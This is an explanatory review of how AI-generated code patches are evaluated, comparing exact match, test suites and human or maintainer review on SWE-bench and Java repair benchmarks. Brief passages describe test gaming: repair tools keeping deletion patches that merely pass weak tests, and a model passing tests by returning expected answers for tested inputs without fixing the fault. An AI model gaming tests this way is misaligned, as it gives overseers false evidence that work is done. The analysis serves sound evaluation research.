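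Given the files to edit and one attempt per bug, the SWE-RL model solved 34.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and the original Llama solved 5.4%. Much of that difference comes from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original Llama's answers had the right format. A version of Llama trained on worked examples made from the same fixes is a fairer comparison. It got the format right as often as the SWE-RL model and solved 29.6%.

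This reward penalises correct patches that differ from the reference, and the paper concedes that it may discourage the model from exploring equivalent solutions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tries to reduce the problem by asking another language model whether the generated patch and the reference have the same meaning, and using the probability of "yes" as the reward. An exact match gets 1, an output that can't be parsed gets −1, and returning the original code gets 0, which removes the incentive to copy it.

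The gain from this change was small. When given the right files, the starting model solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks. Training with text similarity raised this to 42.6%, and training with judged meaning raised it to 43.0%. When a search step chose the files, the starting model solved 38.8%, compared with 41.2% after training with text similarity and 42.3% with judged meaning. Text similarity did slightly better when the researchers set every reward below 0.5 to zero, which suggests that low similarity scores are mostly noise.

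The main argument for using the reference is that it works where nobody can run the code. SWE-RL drew 32 bugs at each of 1,600 training steps, about 51,000 draws, without building any of the projects. According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, the resources needed to run so many test environments had limited earlier work to about 10,000 distinct tasks. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and similarly recommends tests as the main reward where they exist, and similarity where tests are missing or weak, as they often are for vulnerabilities.

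Tests can also give partial credit. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) adds together rewards for passing the whole suite, for the share of failing tests that the patch fixes, and for the share of passing tests that it doesn't break. *BoostAPR* (2026) combines the share of tests passed with a penalty for large edits. Neither reward compares the patch with the developer's.

Zhu and colleagues use tests to decide whether a patch works and the reference only to judge its size. A failing patch gets −0.2, and a passing one gets 0.1 minus its excess. On kinds of bug absent from the model's training, 78.2% of repairs passed with this reward, with an average excess of 0.05. With a reward based on correctness alone, the figures were 73.5% and 0.19. The penalty is severe, since a passing patch with an excess above 0.3 gets less than a failing one, even if it is a valid alternative. For `mean`, though, C does better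 under this reward than under any similarity score. It would get 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the developer's own patch. The faulty candidate D would get 0.04, because it passes both tests.

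## Running tests instead of comparing text

Candidate L, which divides with `//`, gets higher similarity scores than the correct patches B and C. Adding the test `mean([1, 2]) == 1.5` would catch the error, since L fails it and A, B and C pass. The wording of the patch then doesn't affect the result, but the scorer still needs the reference patch to choose the tests.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

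SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or a request), the project's code just before the fix, and the developer's fix with its tests. Scoring a candidate takes five steps:

1. Rebuild the old environment: the code at the right commit, plus the versions of Python and the libraries that it needed at the time. This usually goes into a container, a sealed-off system that behaves the same on any machine.
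2. Add the developer's tests and run them without the reference patch and then with it. The tests that fail the first time and pass the second are the fail-to-pass tests. Those that pass both times are the pass-to-pass tests.
3. Go back to the faulty code and apply the candidate patch and the developer's tests.
4. Run the tests and read each result from the log.
5. Count the patch as resolved if every test on both lists passes.

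The first two steps happen once per task, and the other three happen for every candidate. The fail-to-pass tests check that the patch fixes the fault, and the pass-to-pass tests check that it doesn't break anything else. For `mean`, `mean([]) == 0` is the fail-to-pass test and `mean([2, 4]) == 3` is the pass-to-pass test. Without the pass-to-pass test, a patch that replaced the whole function body with `return 0` would count as resolved.

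The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. Brand and Denain criticise the benchmark's focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). Because of this focus, its results may not hold for larger changes.

### What it costs to run old code

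Rebuilding the environment is usually the hard part. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei and colleagues blame incomplete descriptions of the environment for many of the tests they couldn't run. Even a finished benchmark can be hard to run on new machines. On its results page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI covers 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure.

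Some tests also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a different operating system or Python version. Others are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. A scorer can find these tests by running the test suite several times with the reference patch, but this multiplies the machine time.

Tests aren't an option for isolated functions or for changes that don't affect behaviour. Where tests do exist, most of the work is done only once, because the next model's patches can run in the same containers. Human reviewers have to read each new patch from scratch.

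### Pass rates next to exact-match rates

An early comparison comes from Haque, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *FixEval*, who used programs that people had submitted to online judges. Each example pairs a rejected program with the same person's later, accepted version, which serves as the reference. The problems have about 25 tests each. The researchers trained two language models of the time, PLBART and CodeT5. They trained each with and without the judge's verdict on the faulty program, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". These are the results for Java:

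| Method | Exact match | Passes every test | Average share of tests passed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program unchanged | 0% | 0% | 38.0% | 80.3 |
| PLBART | 0.45% | 7.5% | 39.9% | 58.5 |
| PLBART with verdict | 1.46% | 8.4% | 43.9% | 59.8 |
| CodeT5 | 2.96% | 8.7% | 41.0% | 62.3 |
| CodeT5 with verdict | 2.45% | 10.9% | 45.0% | 62.5 |

The pass rates are 3 to 17 times the exact-match rates, except for Python, where they are about 2.5 to 3 times as high. With the verdict as an input, CodeT5 repaired more Java programs but its exact-match rate fell, so a researcher who looked only at exact match would have dropped a useful input.

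The two columns don't cover exactly the same patches. Exact match covers the whole test set, about 43,000 Java pairs, but Haque and colleagues ran tests on only two pairs per problem to save time and memory. The pass rate is also an average over ten candidates per program, and the model's first choice may well do better than its tenth. The gap is therefore approximate, though a factor of three or more is unlikely to come from the sampling alone.

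The third column has the same problem as BLEU. An unchanged faulty program passes 38% of its tests, only two percentage points less than PLBART's repairs. Scores that give partial credit for passing tests should therefore be compared with the unchanged program's score, just as text-similarity scores should.

These tests also compare text, because the judge checks the program's output against a stored answer. Haque and colleagues therefore removed problems with many valid answers and ignored numerical differences below 10⁻⁸. Otherwise the tests would have rejected correct programs whose output differed from the stored answer, much as exact match rejects correct code that differs from the reference.

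Silva and colleagues applied their four levels of verdict to the same ten candidates per bug. The table gives the number of bugs for which at least one candidate of the trained model reached each level:

| Benchmark | Bugs | Plausible | Exact match | AST match | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 488 | 195 | 124 | 125 | 144 |
| HumanEval-Java | 162 | 118 | 75 | 82 | 109 |
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 25 | 15 | 16 | 20 |

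HumanEval-Java consists of small exercises with bugs that researchers inserted, while GitBug-Java contains real bugs from 2023. On all three benchmarks, between 60% and 64% of the bugs with a plausible patch also have an exact match. For the model without repair training, the share varies more, from 40% on Defects4J to 66% on HumanEval-Java.

Test results and exact match can each rank two models in the wrong order. A second trained version, which received the fault's location in a different format, had plausible patches for 198 Defects4J bugs, three more than the version in the table. But it had five fewer semantic matches (139) and three fewer exact matches (121 against 124), so exact match ranked the two versions in the same order as the reviewers did. On HumanEval-Java, the second version had fewer exact matches than the untrained model (69 against 71) but more semantic matches (108 against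 103). All these differences are small, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two trained versions.

The exact-match share was much smaller in a study of complete projects. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined test-passing patches that three AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. In a subset of 133, chosen because their tasks run on Python 3.10 or later, only 15 (11%) were identical to the developer's patch apart from comments. Much of the gap is probably due to the agents having to find the fault themselves and being able to edit any file, whereas the Java model was given the location and replaced one block of code.

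*PATCHEVAL* both compares patches with a reference and runs tests on them. The comparison is possible for all 1,000 vulnerabilities, but Wei and colleagues treat the 230 with runnable tests as the main evidence. A patch has to pass a security test, which tries the attack, and then the project's unit tests, which check ordinary functions. Ten language models produced 478 patches that stopped the attack, but 66 of these (14%), including 12 from DeepSeek-V3, then failed the unit tests.

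The researchers asked language models to judge whether each generated patch was equivalent to the reference patch. The judges agreed with the tests on 76% to 81% of patches. Agreement this high is easy to reach when most patches fail the tests. GPT-4.1 passed the tests for 43 of the 230 vulnerabilities, so a judge that rejected all of its patches would also have agreed with the tests 81% of the time.

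### Repairs that only delete code

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, and older repair tools produced such patches in large numbers. GenProg, RSRepair and AE edited C programs, ran the tests, and kept whatever passed. According to the original papers, GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 defects, AE 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair all 24 that it tried. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, ran the patches again and read them:

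| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the drop from the first column to the second comes from faulty scoring scripts. Some scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error", without checking its output, so a patch that made the program stop early could pass.

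The drop from the second column to the third comes from weak tests. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, either removing a line or block or inserting a `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. If a feature crashes and few tests use it, removing the feature makes the failing test pass. Some of these patches deleted security checks and introduced buffer overflows.

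Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, the forerunner of jKali, to show how easily a patch could pass the tests. Kali can only remove functionality, yet it found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other tools. The team then added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It found no patches, so better tests removed the false positives but didn't lead the tool to better repairs.

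Exact match would have measured GenProg's performance far more accurately. If the developers' fixes were correct, it would have counted at most 2 repairs instead of 55.

The tests did so badly partly because the tools searched for patches that passed them. A tool that tries thousands of edits and keeps the first to pass is likely to find any gap in the tests. Models on SWE-bench don't have access to the scoring tests, so their wrong patches pass only if the tests happen to miss the error. A model can also deliberately pass tests without fixing the fault, for example by returning the expected answer only for the input a test uses.

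### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

Wang and colleagues looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified. Their three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, had 877 patches that counted as resolved.

The researchers first ran more of the existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the fix, but a patch can break something that another file tests. When the researchers ran every test file in each project, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference passed. They left out tests of coding style, such as a check for spaces at the end of a line. In one Django task, an agent had rewritten the code that encodes session data in an old format, and the existing decoder for that format could no longer read the result.

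Next, they had a language model write new tests. Their program, PatchDiff, found functions that the developers' tests call and that lead to the edited code. For up to ten such functions, it gave GPT-4o mini both patches and prompted it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It ran each such test 20 times per patch to remove flaky ones. PatchDiff found different behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

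A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers read a sample of 77 of these patches, together with the issue, the code and the test results. They judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. In one of the 51, the task was to make it possible to save a Matplotlib figure to a file. Both patches do that, but once the file is loaded, the figure's drawing surface is available only with the developer's patch.

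Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one SymPy task, the program rejected points with real coordinates when automatic evaluation was off, reporting that imaginary coordinates weren't allowed. The developer corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it when evaluation was off, so the program accepted imaginary coordinates too. Six other patches fixed only part of the problem, three made unnecessary changes that altered the program's behaviour, and two contained plain mistakes, such as catching a type of error that the file never defines.

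If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, including some that failed the wider test run but that PatchDiff hadn't flagged. The 11% counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%, so most of the uncertainty comes from vague issue descriptions rather than sample size. The maintainers in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* rejected a larger share, but they also judged code quality.

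*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach but checked far more agents. It used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. Whenever the reference patch and a generated patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been too weak. The model calls cost about $1.60 per task, and running the tests took 300 hours.

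One of the weak tests came from Seaborn, a plotting library. The patch was supposed to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values. An IBM agent's patch removes missing values from the `x` and `y` columns separately, then raises an error if the columns differ in length. The developer's test has missing values in both columns, so the lengths still match and the patch passes. If only `x` has a missing value, the function raises an error. Missing values in different rows of the two columns could be worse, because the lengths would match but the function would pair the wrong values.

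The new tests exposed 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in Lite whose original tests were too weak. Of the patches that had passed those tests, 92 of 584 (16%) in Verified and 170 of 599 (28%) in Lite were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks where the researchers had already found a problem, so they are a poor estimate of how often a passing patch is wrong across the whole benchmark.

Yu and colleagues also found errors in step 4, where a short script extracts the test names and results from the log. Some tests print their name on one line and a comment on the next, and the script mistook the comment for the name, so one Django task listed a test called "Regression for #9362". The test lists were wrong for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, and correcting them showed that 79 patches had passed by mistake.

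With both corrections, 11 of 45 agents changed rank on Verified. The leader, from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and second-place devlo fell from 54.2% to the same score.

Both studies include the same OpenHands entry, which had 265 passing patches. The *UTBoost* corrections removed six, and running all the developers' existing tests removed 19. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 72. The number of wrong patches an audit finds depends heavily on its method, and a small number may only mean that the new tests weren't demanding enough. Running the whole existing suite takes the least work of the three methods, since nobody has to write new tests.

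### Correct patches that fail the tests

Tests can also be too demanding. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem that they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
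|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check behaviour that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

An example of the first kind comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint to use type hints, which are programmers' notes on what type a variable has, when it draws diagrams of a program. The developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch does the same work in a function with a different name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run.

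The SymPy task whose description mentions only one of three faults is an example of the second kind, because its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests because of the other two.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Some of the other 362 tasks may also have narrow tests, since o3's success shows only that the tests accept one way of writing the fix. The audit counted tasks rather than patches, so it doesn't measure what share of correct patches the tests reject.

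Still, 16% is a lot when the best published score was 80.9%. If all 82 of those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and most of the top model's failures would be due to flaws in the benchmark. But some models do pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on knowledge of the later release notes. Tests that require unstated details therefore favor models that have seen the fix.

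OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. An automated review with a final human check marked 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 249. The two reviews differed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. Missing tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones because they don't cause correct patches to fail.

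### How the errors compare

If a scorer compares the whole change strictly and the tests are reliable, any patch that exact match accepts also passes the tests, because it is identical to the reference, which passes them. A correct patch that fails the tests because it lacks `get_annotation` would also fail an exact match, and a copy of a faulty reference would pass both. Unlike exact match, tests also accept patches that reach the expected results in another way. How much tests improve on exact match depends on how many of those extra patches are correct.

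For the first three rows, the table below counts the semantic matches from Silva and colleagues as correct patches, one per bug. For SWE-bench Verified, it applies the estimate that 11% of patches are wrong to the 133 patches that Wang and colleagues compared with the reference.

| Patches | Correct, but not an exact match | Passed the tests, but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Java model, Defects4J | 20 of 144 (14%) | 51 of 195 (26%) |
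| Trained Java model, HumanEval-Java | 34 of 109 (31%) | 9 of 118 (8%) |
| Trained Java model, GitBug-Java | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Three agents, SWE-bench Verified | about 103 of 118 (87%) | about 15 of 133 (11%) |
| GenProg, C programs | not measured | 16 of 18 (89%) |

On Defects4J, exact match comes closer than tests to the true number of repaired bugs. Reviewers found 144, compared with 124 by exact match and 195 by tests. On GitBug-Java the two methods are equally far off, and on HumanEval-Java the tests are much closer. The tests are also far closer on SWE-bench Verified, where exact match would identify only 15 of roughly 118 correct patches.

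The SWE-bench row is the least certain. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 56 of those 133 patches, a higher share than in the full set, so more than 11% of the 133 may be wrong. But even if all 56 were wrong and the rest correct, exact match would accept only 15 of 77 correct patches.

The Java rows probably make tests look less accurate than they are. The reviewers asked whether a patch was equivalent to the developer's, so they counted a sound repair as wrong if it behaved differently in some unusual case. They also read only patches that had passed the tests, so these rows leave out correct patches that failed. The evidence that tests reject correct patches comes from OpenAI's audit.

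The last column ranges from 8% to 89%, so a scorer can't assume a typical error rate for tests. The rate depends on how thorough the tests are and whether the repair tool could use them while searching for a patch. If it could, the scorer needs a second set of tests that the tool has never run.

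## How people judge patches, and how exact match compares

The error rates for tests depend on the verdicts of people who read the patches, and those people also make mistakes. The verdicts come from several kinds of reader. Researchers can label the patches that their own repair tool produced, or ask outside developers who built neither the tool nor the faulty program to label them. Maintainers can review patches as pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. A company can also show patches to its programmers while they work and count how many they use.

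Researchers and outside developers usually judge whether a patch does the same thing as the original developer's. Maintainers judge whether they want the code in their project, and programmers at work judge whether the patch is useful to them at that moment. Exact match can therefore agree well with one kind of judgement and badly with another.

### How the question affects the answer

*RXSynth* (2026) is a collection of generated pairs of Java methods, each containing a method with a fault that raises an exception and a repaired version. Two programmers with Java experience separately checked 170 of these pairs. One accepted 28% and the other 57%. Both thought they had to check whether the repaired method could still raise that exception anywhere, but a patch only had to remove one particular fault. GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs and accepted 32% under the broader question and 86.5% under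 the narrower one.

Most studies of program repair show the rater the developer's patch and ask whether the candidate is equivalent to it, or how close it is. The reviewers for SeCuRepair and *ComBench* judged patches this way. The method is practical because someone who doesn't know the project has little else to judge by, but it biases the verdict towards the reference. In the version of the `mean` bug where empty generators should also return 0, candidate K handles generators and the developer's patch doesn't. A rater who compares the two has to answer that they aren't equivalent, although K is the better fix.

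Raters who are asked whether a candidate is equivalent to the developer's patch have to say yes when the two are identical, even if both are wrong. Their labels can therefore be used to count the correct patches that exact match misses, but not the wrong patches it accepts.

Without the reference patch, raters may not understand a bug well enough to judge a fix. Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, criticised an experiment that asked students and developers how acceptable they found various patches. The raters had the patch and a link to the bug report, but didn't know the code. Monperrus doubted that anyone could understand such a bug within about 30 minutes, and thought the raters were really judging whether the code "looks good".

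*SWE-Cycle* (2026) measured how seeing the reference affected an automated judge, using test scripts as the standard. With the reference, the judge's false-positive rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%, while its false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. In one case, the judge without the reference marked down a working alternative fix because of leftover merge markers in a test file, while the judge with the reference recognised that the fix was equivalent.

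So showing a judge the reference doesn't necessarily make it reject correct patches that differ from the reference. But this experiment counts any patch that fails the test script as incorrect, so when the judge wrongly rejects a correct patch that failed the script, the rejection counts as a success. People may also react to the reference differently from a language model.

### Researchers who label their own tools' patches

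In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2017), Martinez, Xuan and colleagues ran three repair tools of their own, jGenProg, jKali and Nopol, on 224 bugs from Defects4J. The tools produced 84 patches that passed all the tests. For each one, a researcher studied the bug, the generated patch and the developer's patch, then presented the analysis to a second researcher in a live session. They called a patch correct if it was identical or equivalent to the developer's, which they assumed was right. If they had doubts or disagreed, they labelled the patch unknown.

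They judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and left 12 undecided. The share of correct patches is therefore between 13%, if all the undecided ones are incorrect, and 27%, if they are all correct.

Martinez and colleagues didn't distinguish incorrect patches from undecided ones entirely consistently. They also rated how hard each patch was to judge, and used "expert" for patches they couldn't validate because they lacked knowledge of the subject. They gave eight patches this rating, but labelled four of them incorrect. By that definition, these four arguably belong with the undecided patches.

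Judging the patches took more than ten full days. Some patches needed a few minutes and others several hours, and for the harder ones the researchers had to run the program in a debugger. Few studies with thousands of patches could spend this much time on each one.

Studies with two or more raters often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

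Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they assigned labels independently, each at their usual rate. Suppose two raters each accept 20 of 100 patches and agree on 90. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so κ is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.69. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On a common scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as substantial agreement. Yet of the 25 patches that at least one rater accepts in this example, both accept only 15.

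Two of the researchers who built Recoder, a neural repair tool for Java, separately compared every patch with the developer's. They counted a patch as correct only if both judged it correct, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.98. Recoder changes a single place in the code, which makes the comparison easier, and the two raters knew the tool and used the same rule.

The two raters in *Decided or Open?* (2026) labelled 104 patches independently and agreed on all of them. They accepted a patch only if it behaved like the developer's fix on every input that could reach the method. The 104 included 60 patches that people had already judged, mixed in as a check. By contrast, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of only 0.31 among three raters at Google who each wrote their own criteria.

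Raters who share a strict rule can agree perfectly and still be wrong. For example, two raters who both apply the rule "same as the developer's fix" will both reject candidate K. Some questions also leave more room for opinion than others. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang and colleagues had experts label patches from two tools. For one tool, Kumushi, the experts agreed 86% of the time on whether a patch removed the cause of the bug, but only 74% of the time on whether it contained an unrelated change.

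### Thirty-five outside developers

Researchers may be lenient with their own tools. Le, Bao and colleagues tested this in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2019) by having outsiders relabel 189 patches, drawn at random from sets that three research groups had already labelled. The patches came from eight tools and covered 13 Java projects.

The judges were 35 professional developers with an average of 3.5 years' experience, split into seven groups of five. Everyone in a group judged the same patches. A web page showed the human-written patch, under the heading "Correct Patch", next to the generated one. It also linked to the full source files, the project, and the failing test with its output. The judges answered "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" when asked whether the generated patch was semantically equivalent to the correct one.

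All five developers gave the same definite answer for 118 patches (62%). At least three agreed on a definite answer for 187 patches, judging 35 correct and 152 incorrect. The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.69, the same as in the example with 100 patches.

The next table compares the majority's verdicts with the labels from the research groups:

| Research groups' label | Majority: correct | Majority: incorrect | No majority | Total |
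|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 10 | 2 | 45 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 133 | 0 | 135 |
| Undecided | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Le and colleagues report that the research groups' labels match the outside majority's for 166 of the 187 patches (88.8%), and conclude that researchers' labels are fairly reliable. But 133 of those matches are patches that both sides rejected. For counting successful repairs, the patches that the research groups called correct matter more. The outside majority confirmed 33 of those 45 patches (73%).

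Of those 45 patches, 24 come from ACS and S3, two tools whose builders had supplied labels. The builders may have favoured their own tools, but the totals don't show whether they did or just made honest mistakes. Le, one of the builders of S3, also had a stake in the result.

In at least one of the ten disputed cases, the outsiders have a good argument. The bug is in a stopwatch class from the Commons Lang library. Stopping a watch that was already paused overwrote the time at which it had been paused:

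```java
if (this.runningState == STATE_RUNNING)    // developer
if (-1 == stopTime)                        // repair tool Nopol
    stopTime = System.currentTimeMillis();
```

The class normally sets `stopTime` to −1 while the watch is running, so the two conditions look equivalent, and the researchers had labelled Nopol's patch correct. But the class also has a `split` method, which stores an intermediate time in `stopTime` while the watch keeps running. If the user then stops the watch, Nopol's version keeps the intermediate time. The faulty program handled this case correctly, so the patch introduced a new error.

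The outsiders' verdicts also have weaknesses. Each developer had up to an hour for 27 patches, or about two minutes per patch. Martinez and colleagues spent roughly an hour on each of theirs, if their ten days were ordinary working days. The developers also had to judge whether patches were equivalent to the reference, so some of the ten patches may be sound repairs that behave differently from it. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that the developers weren't the projects' maintainers, so their consensus can't replace the missing specification.

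Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority about a patch to look at it again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to the majority's. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, another considered a small difference important, and the third accepted the patch because its intention was similar to the developer's. This suggests that many of the dissenting answers were slips. But nobody asked the developers in the majority to look again, so we don't know how many of them would have changed their minds.

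The study also compared the developers with two programs that generate tests, DiffTGen and Randoop. A generated patch counted as incorrect if a test gave different results on it and on the developer's version of the code. DiffTGen marked 27 patches as incorrect and Randoop 31, including seven that both marked. The majority had rejected all 51 of these patches, so the tests raised no false alarms by the majority's judgement, but they missed the other 101 patches that the majority had rejected.

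Tests and readers therefore work well together. Generated tests showed that four patches the research groups had called undecided or correct were in fact incorrect. Three of these match patches that Martinez and colleagues had left undecided. The fourth is a GenProg patch for the bug Math-73. It is probably the same patch that Martinez and colleagues' version of GenProg produced for that bug, which they list as correct and easy to judge.

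### Maintainers who review patches as pull requests

METR asked four maintainers whether they would merge a patch, rather than whether it was equivalent to the developer's. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, wrote the patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

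The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it was at the time of the issue. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered the real fix. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also rated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

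METR's review differed from normal review in two ways. The automatic checks that usually run on a pull request didn't work on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also told them not to object if a patch lacked new tests, which made it easier for the models' patches to pass review.

Averaged over the five models, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share with a patch that passed the tests. The maintainers had accepted 68% of the developers' own patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 to adjust for their strictness. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced a mergeable patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

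The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers reject good patches from models as often as they rejected the developers' patches.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the results can't distinguish a strict project from a strict maintainer. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, so METR can't report a kappa either.

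METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But the 31 patches weren't a random sample, and OpenAI's audit of tasks its model struggled with found far more faulty tests, so tests may reject valid patches more often than METR found.

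METR's study was also limited to three of the benchmark's 12 projects, one way of running the models as agents, and models from September 2025 or earlier. The models had a single attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after the first review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. METR found weak signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

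### What 68% means for exact match

The labelling studies assume that the developer's patch is correct, so an identical candidate always passes. In METR's study, by contrast, the four maintainers judged 47 developer-written patches without knowing that these were the references. Exact match would give these patches a score of 100%, but the maintainers accepted only about 32 of them. They could therefore be expected to reject about a third of the patches from a model that reproduced every reference word for word.

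This doesn't mean that a third of the references are faulty. On average, the maintainers rated the developers' patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they gave about 85% of them a rating of at least 80%, so many of the objections were probably small. The projects had merged these patches years earlier, perhaps after a discussion that the new reviewer hadn't seen, and a project's standards can change. METR's breakdown of reasons covers only the models' patches, so it doesn't show how many developers' patches the maintainers considered wrong.

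An exact match is still better evidence that a maintainer would accept a patch than a passing test run is. The maintainers accepted 68% of the developers' patches, compared with about 39% of the models' patches that had passed the tests. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model is more likely to match the developer's patch on simple fixes, which maintainers may accept more often anyway. Exact matches are also rare among agents' SWE-bench patches.

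### Faults and matters of style

Merge rates alone can hide a change in the number of correct patches. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose. But on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them and maintainers objected only to code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

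A scorer measuring how many correct patches exact match misses should count a patch as correct if maintainers rejected it only for quality. METR recorded only the main reason for each rejection, so a patch with several problems is listed under just one of them.

The progress ratings also indicate how serious the objections were. If every patch rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable counts as a success, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap comes from patches that needed only a little more work.

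METR applied a stricter standard in its earlier *Research Update* (2025). Its own staff used a checklist to judge one model's patches for 18 larger tasks, and a single failing, such as missing documentation or a formatting error, made a patch unmergeable. A checklist shows why a patch failed, but staff from outside a project may not know which failings its maintainers would overlook.

### Real merges as a verdict

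Maintainers have already judged millions of pull requests by merging or closing them. These decisions are an imperfect source of data for a scorer because they depend on more than the code.

Reviewers know, or can guess, who wrote a patch, and this can bias their judgement. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers to rate how willing they would be to accept changes without asking for an explanation, if the changes had passed the automatic checks. They gave separate ratings for changes by people and by AI. For every type of change, more reviewers rated the AI version lower than rated it higher. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, where 146 reviewers rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. METR's maintainers didn't know the source of a patch, which limits this bias.

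A closed pull request isn't good evidence of a fault either. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at contributions that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Some were incorrect or didn't build. Others broke a project's rules on AI, went to a maintainer who opposed AI code in general, or simply looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of them without comment.

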